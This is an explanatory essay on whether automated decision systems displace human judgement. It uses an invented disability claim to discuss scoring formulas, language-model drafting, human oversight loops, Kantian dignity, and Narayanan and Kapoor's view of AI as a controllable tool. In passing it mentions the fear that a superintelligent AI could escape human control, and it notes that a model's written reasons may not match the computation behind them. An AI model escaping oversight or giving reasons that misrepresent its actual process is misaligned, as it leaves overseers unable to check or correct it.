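# Whether automated decision systems remove human judgement and reduce people to data sources

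## What automated decisions are, and where human judgement enters them

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make decisions about people that officials, managers or clinicians used to make, such as who gets a benefit, a loan or a job interview. In the strict sense, a decision is automated only if software determines the outcome and nobody considers the case. In the looser arrangement, called decision support, software scores, ranks, summarises or recommends, and a person formally decides. Governments use both. American states use such tools in awarding Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, and some local authorities use them to choose which reports of child neglect a social worker should follow up.

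People disagree about what automated decision systems do to human judgement. The displacement view is that these systems take judgement away from people and treat them as data. The tool view is that the systems are instruments, and that people and institutions control how they are used. The procedure view is that fixed statistical procedures often produce better and more consistent decisions than people do, so less judgement may be a gain. Much of the disagreement depends on where in a decision anyone could exercise judgement, which a single claim can illustrate.

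### One claim, from form to letter

Suppose Ruth, who is 54 and cleaned offices until her back gave out, claims a disability benefit. (Ruth, her agency and its numbers are invented.) She still works six hours a week because her sister drives her to one small office and does the lifting.

The agency starts by gathering data. Ruth fills in a form, and software pulls her payroll and clinic records from other databases. An official with time to spare could phone her and ask what the six hours consist of, but the form's box for weekly hours only accepts a number. The designers decided months earlier which questions to ask and which databases to search.

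The agency's analysts then picked three features, the recorded quantities that enter the calculation: whether the diagnosis is on an approved list, how many times the claimant visited a clinic in the past year, and how many hours a week she works. They used judgement in picking these, but about claimants in general, and none of the three features records anything about the sister.

From the features the software computes a score:

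score = 20 + 25 (if the diagnosis is on the list) + 2 × clinic visits − 3 × weekly hours

Ruth has a listed diagnosis, seven visits and six hours, so the formula gives her 20 + 25 + 14 − 18 = 41. It subtracts 18 for the six hours no matter who did the lifting, whereas a caseworker without the formula could count those hours for less after hearing about the sister.

The agency pays claimants who score 50 or more. Ruth would have scored exactly 50 if she worked three hours a week, so she loses the benefit because she works a fourth. Any threshold risks two kinds of mistake, paying people who don't qualify and turning away people who do. At 40 the agency would pay Ruth along with some people who don't qualify, and at 60 it would turn away more of those people but also more people like Ruth. Data can help the agency estimate how many mistakes of each kind a threshold will produce, but not decide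 which kind is worse. A minister or director has to choose the threshold, and software then applies it to every claim.

An officer now sees "41, recommend refusal" on her screen. She could open the file, ring Ruth and pay the claim anyway. But the agency could have arranged her work so that she won't, by giving her sixty files to clear by five o'clock and requiring a written justification only when she departs from the recommendation. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong, also makes her more likely to follow the recommendation. The agency could also drop the review and send the refusal without anyone having read the claim.

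Ruth gets her letter and appeals. A tribunal could hear her and her sister and decide the case afresh. Or the appeal could just run the same formula on the same three numbers, which would give 41 again. Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, worried about this in 1972. He warned that once no human is responsible for "what the machine says", nobody has any basis for challenging it (quoted in David Berry, *The Limits of Computation*, 2023).

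The phrase "the system decided" can cover several of these events at once. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) distinguish prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. In Ruth's case, the 41 stands in for a prediction that her claim does not qualify, "refuse" is the recommendation, the officer's signature is the decision, and withholding the payment is the execution. An agency can truthfully report that an officer made every decision even if she saw only what the software showed her.

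### Rules, scores and language models

Ruth's 41 could come from a set of hand-written rules. Officials would have chosen the 25 and the 3 and written them into a policy. Most such systems use simpler rules, such as refusing a claim if the claimant works more than sixteen hours or if the form lacks a doctor's signature. Anyone with access to the rules can read them, and the same facts always give the same result. Weizenbaum's description of machine output fits these systems best. He refused to call it judgement because it was "nothing more than a determined calculation". Berry also quotes this line in a later essay, *Judging Computation* (2024). All the judgement in a rule system is exercised when someone drafts the rules, so the system does badly on cases the drafter didn't foresee.

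The same formula could also be a statistical score fitted to past cases. Analysts would take, say, 100,000 old claims with known outcomes and run a procedure to find the weights that reproduce those outcomes with the least error. Nobody would then have decided that an hour of work lowers the score by three points. The score still depends heavily on which outcomes the analysts chose. If they used officers' original decisions, it imitates those officers, including their mistakes, and if they used tribunal decisions, it reflects only the people who appealed. Ruth could argue with each of the four numbers in her formula, but a large machine-learning model may combine thousands of features in ways that no official can state as a reason.

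A large language model works from the file itself. Developers train it on large amounts of human text to predict the next piece of text, then tune it to follow instructions. The agency could give it everything the agency holds on Ruth, including a doctor's letter that mentions the sister, and instruct it to apply the benefit rules and draft a recommendation. Nobody has to choose features beforehand, and the draft may well mention the sister, though neither the rules nor the score had a place for her. This weakens any argument that software can only handle what its designers foresaw. But the model also generates the reasons in the draft, and these need not match the computation that led to the recommendation. *Judging Computation* traces the opacity of these models partly to hidden training data and partly to the difficulty of following what happens inside them. Given tools, a language model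 can also work as an agent, carrying out many steps without an instruction for each. It could then request the clinic records, write to the employer and send the letter, leaving the agency fewer natural points for a person to intervene.

An office can combine all of these. For example, a rule might reject incomplete forms, a score might sort the rest, and a language model might summarise the file for the officer.

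### What judgement is

Judging a case means weighing its details, including those nobody foresaw when writing the rules, and taking responsibility for the result. Two writers on computing have tried to explain how this differs from what machines do.

Weizenbaum came to the question through ELIZA, a program he built at MIT in the 1960s. It parodied a psychotherapist by looking for keywords in a typed sentence and turning the sentence back as a question. He was startled by how quickly people became emotionally involved with it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he wrote that "there is all the difference between deciding and choosing". According to Just Tech's short summary of the book, deciding is a computational activity that someone could eventually program, while choosing is the product of judgement and can take in things that have no number, such as emotions. Comparing Ruth's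 41 with the threshold of 50 is deciding, but the officer is choosing if he or she pays Ruth anyway because of what he or she has learned about the sister, and setting the threshold at 50 was also a choice.

He granted that computers can make judicial decisions and may even reach correct ones, but always "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". A study showing that the score is more accurate than the officer would therefore not change his mind, which will exasperate anyone who thinks that what an agency owes Ruth is the right answer. On the same page he gives a more modest argument, that nobody yet knows how to make computers wise, so we ought not now to give them tasks that demand wisdom. He seems to have held both views, though the second could stop applying if somebody learns how to make computers wise, while the first would still apply.

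The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith drew a similar distinction between reckoning and judgment in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Reckoning is skill at calculation, which computers have in abundance. Judgment is deliberative thought "grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action" and suited to the situation. Smith also called judgment dispassionate, and Melanie Mitchell explains in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI* that he meant fair and open-minded, while still caring about the world. Smith wrote that existing computers "don't give a damn", but a system that judges has to tell right from wrong and care about the difference.

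He feared that people would rely on reckoning where a situation needs judgment, and that, impressed by reckoning, they would come to expect human thinking to resemble it. Ruth's refusal would be an example of the first. An example of the second would be a manager who grades the officer on how often her decisions agree with the score.

Smith wrote in 2019 that no approach to AI had even begun on judgment, and Mitchell holds that this is still true now that language models are in wide use. She argues that these models started from what human intelligence had already achieved, because people had already put the world into words. Smith's claim is about what matters to a system, so better performance can't refute it, but that also makes it hard to test. There are also older objections to separating judgment from reckoning. Thomas Hobbes held in the seventeenth century that reason is nothing but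 reckoning, and a utilitarian who thinks the right act is the one that produces the most welfare could agree that deciding well is mostly difficult calculation. Smith gives no test for telling which tasks need judgment, and his standard is demanding enough that an officer with sixty files will often fail to meet it.

A person's involvement in a decision doesn't show that anyone exercised judgement, because people too can calculate without judging. Weizenbaum quoted the political theorist Hannah Arendt's remark about policymakers who "did not judge; they calculated". An officer who only follows a checklist does by hand what the software does faster. MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Humans Lose When We Let AI Decide* lists imagination, reflection and empathy among the capacities that judgement draws on, and an office can employ many people without giving any of them a chance to use those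 capacities.

### In, on and over the loop

Engineers and regulators describe a person's role in relation to a loop, the repeated cycle in which a system takes in data and produces an output. A human in the loop must approve each output before it takes effect. In Ruth's agency, an officer signs every letter, so the system is, at least formally, decision support.

A human on the loop monitors the system and steps in on exceptions. The software would send the letters itself, and the officer would open only the claims it flags, perhaps those within five points of the threshold. Ruth's score is nine points below, so the officer would not open her claim. Her decision would be automated, even though a conscientious person is monitoring the system.

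Writers use "human over the loop" less consistently. In its most useful sense, it means that people set the system's purpose, rules and limits, check its overall performance and can withdraw it, but don't follow individual outputs. The director who chose 50, reads the yearly error figures and could switch the system off is over the loop. She never sees a claimant's file, but she has more power than any officer over what happens to claimants.

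The three terms describe a person's place in the decision process and what she is entitled to do, but not how long she spends reviewing a case, what information she can see, or whether her disagreement would be welcome.

### Three ways of being a source of data

The complaint that these systems turn people into data sources runs together three different relations, and Ruth could stand in all of them.

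She may be an author of training text. If she once wrote on a public forum about living with back pain, a language model may have learned to write about back pain partly from her posts. Berry says the machinery behind ChatGPT may hold millions of traces of people's writing and conversation without their knowledge or consent. Authorship raises worries about permission, payment and credit, which would remain even if no one ever used the model to decide anything about her.

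Ruth also has a profile, the set of recorded features that a system uses to represent her. The scoring formula uses only her listed diagnosis, seven visits and six hours. A system may also infer features, so a profile can include a "risk" that the person never reported and may not know about. One worry is that the profile omits something that would have changed the outcome and that Ruth has no way to add it. Weizenbaum's objection was broader. He thought that "an individual is dehumanized whenever he is treated as less than a whole person", which, taken literally, would make paper forms and numbered queues dehumanizing too.

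A model may also simulate Ruth's answers. Suppose the agency wants to know how claimants would react to a new form. Instead of asking them, it uses a language model as a simulated respondent, instructing it to reply as a 54-year-old former cleaner with a bad back would. This leads to no decision about Ruth's own claim, and nobody has to open her file. But she could lose the chance to be asked, and to give an answer the agency didn't expect.

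### Control of the system and judgement of the case

Arguments about automated decisions often confuse whether people control the system with whether anyone judges the individual case. Either can be true without the other. Ruth's director has about as much control over the system as anyone could, since she picked the threshold and can scrap the software tomorrow, but it may be that nobody judged Ruth's claim. In another agency, an officer may read the file with care and pay the claim, even though the formula belongs to a contractor and no one in the agency can inspect or change it.

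The tool view mostly addresses who controls the system, while the displacement view mostly objects to how individual cases are decided, which is one reason their defenders talk past each other. Moser, den Hond and Lindebaum, in *Does algorithmic reckoning harm our ability for moral judgement?*, fear that reckoning may replace human judgement under an "illusory veneer" of retained control. In an agency like Ruth's, this could happen even if the control is real, because the director may hold it rather than the officer who signs the letters.

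## The view that automation displaces judgement and reduces persons to data

In May 2026, Pope Leo XIV put the displacement view to a worldwide audience in *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), an encyclical (a papal letter on Catholic teaching) about safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence. He signed it on 15 May, 135 years to the day after Leo XIII issued *Rerum Novarum*, a letter on the condition of industrial workers. In paragraphs 92 to 109, Leo XIV argues against leaving decisions about people to software.

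Leo warns that institutions may hand sensitive decisions over entirely to systems that have no mercy and no hope that a person might change. Mercy means sparing someone what the rule prescribes because of something about her or her situation. Writing leniency into a formula is not the same thing. If Ruth's agency ignored everyone's first three hours of work, she would get her benefit, but the new rule would make no allowance for the next unusual claimant, just as the old one made none for her. The point about change matters more for, say, a prisoner asking for parole than for Ruth, since a score built from his record contains nothing about what he has resolved to do.

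Leo also objects that when a system selects some people and rejects others, nobody is accountable for the selection. He denies that such a system is merely a tool, because a system that classifies people is already built on a view of them. Whoever chose weekly hours as a feature in Ruth's formula treated a person's capacity for work as something she has on her own, and the agency now applies that view to every claimant without anyone having to defend it again.

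This last argument works well against people who think software is neutral. It is weaker against people who think software is under control, because they can agree that a formula reflects a view of people but reply that its owners can change it. Paper forms reflect views of people too, so Leo would need to show that a view is harder to notice or remove once it is in software. That is plausible, but it depends on the agency.

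### How numbers change the decision

These worries do not depend on religious belief. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, the legal scholars Solove and Matsumi (2024) arrive at similar ones by asking what happens to a decision when its inputs have to be quantities. They reply to two popular arguments, that people decide so badly that machines must do better, and that people and machines together do better than people alone. Solove and Matsumi think that switching to a machine changes what the decision is about, whereas both arguments assume that the machine and the person are making the same decision.

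The change begins with the data, because designers have to strip out whatever an algorithm can't process, often starting with the explanation for a fact. Solove had written in an earlier book that databases capture "the brute facts of what we do without the reasons". Ruth's six hours are a brute fact, and her sister is the reason. Once the agency has the number, the officer's question changes from whether Ruth could support herself by working to how many hours she reported, which is much easier to answer.

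Solove and Matsumi connect this to the political scientist James Scott's account of how institutions narrow what they look at to make people "legible", meaning easier to measure and calculate with. Adolphe Quetelet, a nineteenth-century founder of social statistics, welcomed this narrowing, writing that the more individuals one observes, the more their peculiarities disappear and the general facts stand out. Someone studying a population needs those general facts, but an officer deciding about Ruth may need to know her peculiarities.

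University admissions show how a formula can also settle a conflict between goals without anyone choosing to. The most consistent way to admit students would be to rank them by grades and test scores. But universities also want some applicants with unusual experience, and a class with a mixture of interests and backgrounds, so they want consistency with exceptions. A formula makes consistency cheap and exceptions awkward. A university that adopts one will probably drift towards consistency, even if nobody there ever argued that consistency mattered more. (Solove and Matsumi grant that grades and scores reflect privilege as well, so a human committee that leans on them isn't neutral either.)

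Solove and Matsumi's most serious example is criminal sentencing. Some American judges see a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime, and much of the argument over these scores is about their accuracy. Solove and Matsumi reply that even an accurate score doesn't determine how much the risk of another crime should count. That depends on what punishment is for, and there is no correct sentence length for a formula to predict. The risk estimate is also unstable, because whether someone reoffends depends partly on the sentence, including whom he meets in prison and whether he gets any education there.

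Eric Loomis, a defendant in Wisconsin, argued in court that the risk score used in his sentencing treated him as data, because it rested on statistics about other people's reoffending instead of on information about him. The state's supreme court rejected this argument in 2016, holding that the score only gave the judge "more complete information". Loomis had a point, but it proves less than it seems to, because judges also rely on what they know about other people. A judge who has sentenced a thousand people draws on what became of them when she sentences the next, and nobody thinks she should forget it. If she looks, though, she can notice that the man in front of her is unlike the others.

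Solove and Matsumi concede that quantification can reveal things nobody would otherwise see, that people sometimes want a standardised decision, and that more use of algorithms might even lead to better outcomes. They object that enthusiasts don't account for the losses. But they don't measure those losses either, so their essay gives reasons to look for damage in a particular system, without showing how often the damage outweighs the gain.

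Language models also weaken part of Solove and Matsumi's case, since an agency that uses one can take account of things it can't count. Solove and Matsumi wrote for a 2023 symposium on ChatGPT and similar technologies, but most of their examples are scores and rankings. Their argument about goals holds up better, because somebody still has to decide how much the sister's help should matter. If the agency never does, whatever weight her help gets in the model's draft will stand by default. Solove and Matsumi wrote that machines couldn't make such value judgements. A current model will readily produce a paragraph weighing one consideration against another, and whether that amounts to judgement goes back to Smith's distinction between reckoning and caring about the result.

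### Lepore's artificial state

Jill Lepore, a historian at Harvard, makes this complaint about government as a whole. In *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State*, published in August 2026, she defines the artificial state as "the rule of humans by machines manufactured by corporations" (quoted in Szalai's 2026 review, *Rule by automation*). In a radio interview with Martin (2026), *Author Jill Lepore discusses new book*, she described it more simply as "government by machine instead of government by consent".

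According to Szalai, Lepore traces the artificial state to a "perfectly sensible" wish for government to run more efficiently, which led from counting people in a census to registering them by number and eventually to governing by data and prediction. Lepore told Martin that most of it happened by accident. For example, George Gallup's pollsters used to knock on doors and then found it quicker to telephone.

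One early step was Simulmatics, a company founded in 1959 that secretly worked for John F. Kennedy's presidential campaign. Lepore wrote an earlier book about it. The company sorted American voters into 480 types, such as "Midwestern, rural, Protestant, lower income, female", an example given in the New York Review of Books' *Simulating Democracy* (2020). A campaign that believes it can calculate what such women will do has less reason to ask them. Lepore thinks something like this has happened to politics generally, with "prediction by calculation" replacing "democratic deliberation", phrases Kavenna quotes in *The Ghost in the Machine*. Her remedy is for people to meet face to face and insist, as she told Martin, that "I am not just a piece of data" but a voter who gets to decide.

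In Harvard FAS's *Jill Lepore on history, dangers of ‘the artificial state’*, Lepore takes from Hannah Arendt the idea that totalitarianism and automation both make human beings superfluous. Superfluous is a useful word for Ruth's position. Once the agency has her form and records, it can finish her claim without hearing from her again, even though it bears her no ill will.

But Lepore doesn't object to every use of machinery in government. In the Scientific American interview *Silicon Valley reads a lot of science fiction*, she described tabulating machines for the census, Social Security numbers and mainframes that process veterans' benefits as simply how modern governments work. She thinks the trouble began around the start of this century, when a libertarian outlook from Silicon Valley shaped the internet and a few corporations came to see themselves as above the nation-state.

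By that standard, Ruth's agency may not belong to the artificial state. If its own analysts wrote the formula under a law that an elected legislature passed, then citizens consented to the arrangement in the ordinary way, however badly it works for Ruth. An agency that rented a secret formula from a company would be a much better example, even if the formula got Ruth's claim right. Lepore mostly asks who governs, while Leo, like Solove and Matsumi, mostly asks how someone decides a case. People often quote these writers as allies, and they are, but an agency could fully meet Lepore's objection without addressing the others' complaints.

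Her evidence also differs. She told Martin that there is "abundant evidence" that digital tools have undermined democracy since social media arrived. That claim is about public debate and elections, so it would give little support to a claim about benefit decisions even if political scientists all accepted it.

Szalai admires the book but finds Lepore's treatment of what the machines are replacing close to sentimental. Lepore writes of the quavering voice vote and the sweating raised hand, but a badly paid worker rushing to the polls before they close is thinking about other things. The same criticism applies to a lot of writing on automated decisions. Such writing can easily compare a formula with an officer who rings Ruth and listens to the sister, when the officer Ruth would really have met might have been ill and handling sixty files.

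### The argument from dignity

To say that an institution treats someone as data is to make a complaint about her dignity, and Immanuel Kant's moral philosophy offers a way to make the complaint exact. Kant held that we must treat humanity "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means", in the translation given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means*. He thought this rule had no exceptions, even where breaking it would do more good overall. If it covers automated decisions, then evidence that a formula is more accurate doesn't excuse the agency. A defender of the displacement view could apply the rule to Ruth as follows:

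1. It is wrong to treat a person merely as a means.
2. An agency that decides Ruth's claim by running her data through a formula uses her as a means to its own ends, such as clearing claims quickly.
3. An agency that uses someone in this way, without anybody considering her case, treats her merely as a means.
4. Therefore the agency wrongs Ruth.

The word "merely" matters because people use each other all the time without doing anything wrong. Diners and waiters, for example, use each other to get dinner and tips.

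It isn't even obvious that the agency uses Ruth. On one account in the encyclopedia, using someone requires doing something to or with her for the sake of an end, and intending her presence or participation to help achieve it. An usher who shoves a spectator aside to reach a child about to fall from a balcony hasn't used the spectator, who was only in the way. Ruth resembles the spectator, since the agency would clear its claims faster if she had never applied.

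The agency more plainly uses the past claimants whose 100,000 files its analysts used to fit the score, because those records help to produce every later decision. Even then, using information about people may not count as using the people themselves. The encyclopedia leaves that question open, giving information about social media activity as an example. Critics of data colonialism make a related complaint on behalf of people whose writing is used to train language models.

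A Kantian can still object to what happened to Ruth, because the rule also requires us to treat people as ends. Kant thought we could wrong people by showing contempt for them, without using them for anything. *The Use of the Formula of Humanity* argues that if both halves of the rule covered only the people we use, it would give us no positive duties to anyone else. The paper proposes limiting only the "merely as a means" half to the people we use. On that reading, the agency could owe Ruth something even if all it did was turn her away.

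The larger gap is in the third premise. Suppose the agency paid Ruth automatically on the day she applied. Nobody would have considered her case, but hardly anyone would say the agency had treated her as a thing. The absence of a human reader therefore can't be what makes the treatment wrong, and some further condition must explain the wrong.

Philosophers have usually looked for that condition in Kant's example of a false promise. A man borrows money and promises to repay it, knowing that he won't. Kant says the lender cannot possibly agree to this treatment, and so cannot share the borrower's end. Interpreters disagree about what "cannot" means here.

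Asking whether a claimant can share the agency's end doesn't separate the cases very well. If the end is to pay everyone who qualifies and refuse everyone who doesn't, Ruth can share it, because she believes she qualifies. If the end is to refuse Ruth in particular, she presumably can't share it. But a claimant whom a patient and scrupulous officer turns down after hearing the whole story can't share the end of refusing him either, and the officer has not treated him merely as a means.

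Another candidate is consent. Kleingeld, in *How to Use Someone ‘Merely as a Means’*, reads Kant as requiring the actual consent of the person used. Ruth signed a form, but she needed the money and had never heard of the formula, so her signature shows very little. Public institutions would also find an actual-consent rule hard to follow. Courts sentence burglars without their consent, for example, although Kleingeld could reply that sentencing someone isn't the same as using him.

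Other philosophers ask only whether the person could have consented. On Christine Korsgaard's account of the false promise, the borrower's lie prevents the lender from choosing whether to contribute to what the borrower is really doing. This seems closer to what bothers people about secret scores. But lost hikers who secretly follow a stranger down a mountain because he knows the way also prevent him from choosing whether to help, and it seems harsh to say that they have wronged him. *Treating Others Merely as Means* (Papadaki 2016) defends accounts of this general kind, and the encyclopedia credits Papadaki with a fix, which is that the secrecy matters only if the person had a right to make the choice.

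With that repair, the argument about Ruth depends on whether she has a right to a say in how the agency decides her claim. It is reasonable to think she does, since the agency has power over her income and she can't take her claim to a competitor. She can only exercise that right if she gets reasons and an appeal. If the agency tells her that it deducted 18 points because of six hours of work, she can respond to that, and she can bring her sister to a tribunal that is free to consider what her sister says. She needs the reasons to know what to contest, and the appeal to have a chance of getting the benefit.

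The third premise should therefore be that an agency fails to treat Ruth as an end if it decides her claim by a procedure that it hides from her or that she cannot realistically contest. This is easier to defend, but it no longer rules out all automated decisions. An agency could let software decide every claim and still meet the condition by providing clear letters and a good tribunal. An officer who refused Ruth's claim by hand and wouldn't tell her why would fail it. Weizenbaum would have thought that this concedes too much, because he objected to the basis on which computers decide, even when their decisions are correct. The revised premise might better accommodate Leo's demand for mercy, since a tribunal with real discretion can be merciful.

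Ronald Green's suggestion, cited in Kerstein's *Notes to Treating Persons as Means* (2023), is an alternative even to the revised premise. Green suggests that we use people as mere means only when we do so in ways that they could not impartially accept. By this test, someone who didn't know whether she would turn out to be Ruth might accept a formula with no appeal if it made far fewer mistakes than officers and tribunals. Kerstein notes that, by a test like this, some people might say a healthy person could accept losing his life to save five others. A Kantian will take that as a reason to distrust the test, while anyone who finds the test attractive is close to judging procedures by their results.

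Experiments can test whether claimants feel demeaned by a score. The Kantian argument doesn't depend on the results, because people can be wronged without knowing it. A borrower who lies about repaying, for example, wrongs the lender even if the lender never finds out.

### Files before computers

The most serious problem for the displacement view is that human bureaucracies reduced people to files long before they had software. A clerk in 1930 could have refused Ruth because of a number in a box, without meeting her or hearing about her sister. Scott's examples of narrowed vision don't depend on computers, and Lepore's own history includes punched cards and identity numbers. If the wrong lies in deciding about people from a few recorded facts, removing the software would leave most of it in place. Files also do people some good, such as protecting Ruth from an officer who went to school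 with her sister and never liked her.

Defenders of the displacement view can accept all this and reply that software makes an old problem worse, partly because of its scale. Solove and Matsumi quote an OECD chapter by Stijn Broecke, who argued that biased software could do more harm in hiring than biased people because of the "volume and velocity" of its decisions. They add that human inconsistency can limit the harm of human bias.

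Suppose twenty of the hundred officers at Ruth's agency refuse to make any allowance for hours worked with help. If claims are assigned at random, about one in five claimants in Ruth's position loses for this reason, and one who applies again will probably get a more sensible officer. Under the formula, every claimant in her position loses, however often they apply.

That is a strong argument about errors nobody catches, but once somebody catches one, scale makes it easier to correct. The director can change the weight on working hours in an afternoon and correct every future claim, while persuading twenty stubborn officers, or waiting for them to retire, could take years. So the reply depends on whether the agency is looking for mistakes and wants to find them. Looking is more urgent with software, because it can send out a year's refusals before a tribunal has heard the first appeal.

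The loss of responsibility is harder to answer. Solove and Matsumi cite a review of earlier research in which Ben Green found that automation can weaken people's sense of control, responsibility and moral agency. In Ruth's agency, the officer can point to the recommendation, the analysts to the past cases, and the director can say truthfully that she only chose a threshold. Bureaucracies have always spread blame this way, but a clerk who refuses a claim has at least handled it, and a tribunal can ask him what he was thinking. If software refuses Ruth's claim with no review, nobody has considered her case, so the tribunal has nobody to ask. The director is still responsible for the system, and a law could make her answer for its results, but she couldn't explain why the agency thought it right to refuse Ruth in particular.

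The bureaucracy objection shows that software did not invent the reduction of people to records. It is less effective against the claim about responsibility, which is strongest where no person reviews the case and weakens as the review becomes more serious. Actual failures of automated systems are better evidence than hypothetical ones of how responsibility is lost and who restores it.

### What has happened already and what may happen

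These writers move between describing the present and warning about the future. Leo warns that sensitive decisions may pass entirely to software, and the force of that warning depends on how much institutions delegate. His claim that a classifying system carries a view of people is about the present, and it was already true of the first scoring formula any agency used.

Solove and Matsumi write mostly about the present. They think that relying on quantities already distorts decisions and that nobody has a workable plan for combining people with machines. They are more tentative about the future, writing that algorithms are not yet ready for the emotional and moral side of decisions about people and "might never be". They could turn out to be wrong about that if models improve, but a score of 41 would still be no more informative about Ruth's sister.

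Lepore's position is the hardest to pin down because she defines the artificial state as both a fantasy and something now under construction. Kavenna quotes her calling it a "fantasy half built". According to Kirkus Reviews' *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State*, she dates the turn to rule by automation to some thirty years ago, and she told Martin that it is "very much underway". Her claim is difficult to test, because if a critic points to working elections and courts, a defender can always reply that the artificial state is not yet finished. She also expects the artificial state to fall and sees this beginning in American campaigns against data centres, though she warns in the book that "nobody should trust historians to make predictions".

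## The view that AI systems remain tools under human direction

Leo XIV denies that a system which classifies people is merely a tool. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, make the fullest recent case for the opposing view. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they call AI "a tool that we can and should remain in control of". They argue mainly against people who expect a superintelligent AI to escape human control, and say little about claimants like Ruth.

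"AI as Normal Technology" calls AI "normal" in the sense that it is like electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal, but through the choices of the people and organisations that adopted them. The paper presents this idea as a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. A reader can accept one without the others. Someone might think today's AI is a tool but doubt that it will stay one, or doubt the prediction and still want governments to make it come true.

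### Why AI might spread slowly where mistakes are serious

The prediction depends on separating methods, applications and adoption. A large language model is a method, and a program that uses one to draft benefit decisions is an application. Adoption begins when an agency starts using the program. A laboratory can improve a method within months, but developers then have to find out what goes wrong in real offices, and the offices have to retrain staff and change their procedures. Electricity took nearly forty years to produce gains in factories, because owners had to redesign whole factories around the production line and change how they hired and trained people. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the gains from AI to take decades too.

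They think it will spread even more slowly where mistakes are serious. In earlier work they listed about fifty uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as commit a crime or mistreat a child, and make decisions about them on that basis. Most of these used decades-old statistics and a small set of handpicked features. None used the transformer, the design behind current language models.

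Safety is a large part of their explanation for slow adoption, because complex models can fail in ways that testing misses. For example, the software company Epic developed a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it was partly copying doctors' diagnoses. Regulators slow adoption further, as the Food and Drug Administration does with medical devices in the United States.

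None of this helps Ruth much. Her simple formula closely resembles the systems on the list, which Narayanan and Kapoor say have proliferated. Although new methods arrive slowly, agencies still decide cases with old ones. Someone could accept everything Narayanan and Kapoor say about speed and be just as worried about lost judgement.

### Control without reading every case

Narayanan and Kapoor think that having a person approve each output rarely works as a way to control a system, although many people assume that control requires it. Checking everything uses up most of the time the software saves, so either the reviewer becomes a "rubber stamp" or a less careful competitor wins.

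People who hold this view would rely on methods that engineers already use for other machinery and software. Auditors can test a system before and during use, and staff can monitor it for unusual behaviour. A circuit breaker can stop it automatically when it passes a set limit, like those that stock exchanges adopted for trading after the 2010 crash. Developers can also restrict which records the software can reach, make its actions reversible, and have it pass uncertain cases to a person.

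Ruth's agency could have an auditor compare a sample of refusals with tribunal decisions every quarter, use a circuit breaker to hold back the letters if refusals doubled in a week, and make each refusal take effect only after thirty days. The audit might even uncover the problem with hours worked with help, if the sample included someone like Ruth and the auditor asked her about those hours. But the agency could run all these checks without anyone reading Ruth's file.

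Narayanan and Kapoor predict that more and more jobs will consist of specifying what AI should do and supervising it, much as factory workers now monitor assembly lines and deal with breakdowns. They expect market forces to drive most of this shift, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth running. Their main example is self-driving cars, where Waymo, which was cautious, leads the industry, while Cruise took more risks and lost its licence. They admit that social media went differently, partly because harms were hard to trace to particular products.

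In this respect a benefits office looks more like social media. A car crash is hard to miss, but a wrongful refusal saves the agency money, and if the claimant doesn't appeal, the agency may never learn of the mistake. Market forces would do little to prevent such errors, so most of the protection would have to come from the law. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that regulation should fill such gaps. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, so the essay offers no reassurance about software that selects targets.

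### What the authors have added since

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explained that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. They restated their thesis as the claim that a long causal chain links the building of AI to its effects on society. In their view, those effects come when people deploy AI, not when a laboratory builds it, so individuals, organisations and legislators have many chances to shape them.

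Narayanan and Kapoor also warned against treating access to AI as use of it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on a given day. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors used AI, but that included having it transcribe dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect doctors to hand over their decisions to AI, because malpractice law and professional codes discourage it. The officer in Ruth's agency is under the opposite pressure, because she has to justify her decision in writing only when she departs from the score.

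In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) describe knowledge work as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". Software engineers decide what to build, write the code, and then test it, maintain it and answer for it. In an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan put each layer at roughly a third of the job. AI shrinks the middle layer, but he and Kapoor think the outer two will remain hard to automate even as models improve.

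This may reassure software engineers, but it should worry Ruth. In a benefits office, deciding would mean settling who qualifies and by what rules, and executing would mean processing claims. An officer who learns about the sister and allows for her help does so while processing a claim, so the officer's judgement is part of the executing work that AI reduces.

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) compared the knowledge worker of the future to a crane operator, who stays in control while the machine does the heavy lifting. He thinks that, for now, an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working where the stakes are high, and running without people. His team had found that models became much more accurate over about two years, while their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.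 An agent that is right 70% of the time could be useful if it always succeeds on the same tasks, because an office could give it only those, but it is much less useful if its failures are unpredictable.

The limit would rule out letting a language-model agent handle Ruth's whole claim unsupervised, but not her formula, which performs only one task.

### The argument that machines are not agents

A more philosophical version of the tool view rests on what counts as an agent, meaning a being that acts rather than a language model with tools. *AI is not an agent*, Margaryan's (2025) essay for the Oxford Internet Institute, responds to the historian Yuval Harari's claim that AI is an agent because it can make decisions by itself. Margaryan replies that agents act with forethought, intentionality, self-reactiveness (roughly, adjusting their conduct as they go) and self-reflexivity (roughly, being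 able to examine their own reasons), and that machines can't currently do these things. She also rejects the popular idea of AI as a collaborator, because collaborators need to be capable of similar kinds of intention and responsibility.

She concludes that AI should serve purposes that people set. She cites the philosophers Josiah Ober and John Tasioulas, who argue that we should develop AI as intelligent tools that help people flourish, not as proxies for human agency.

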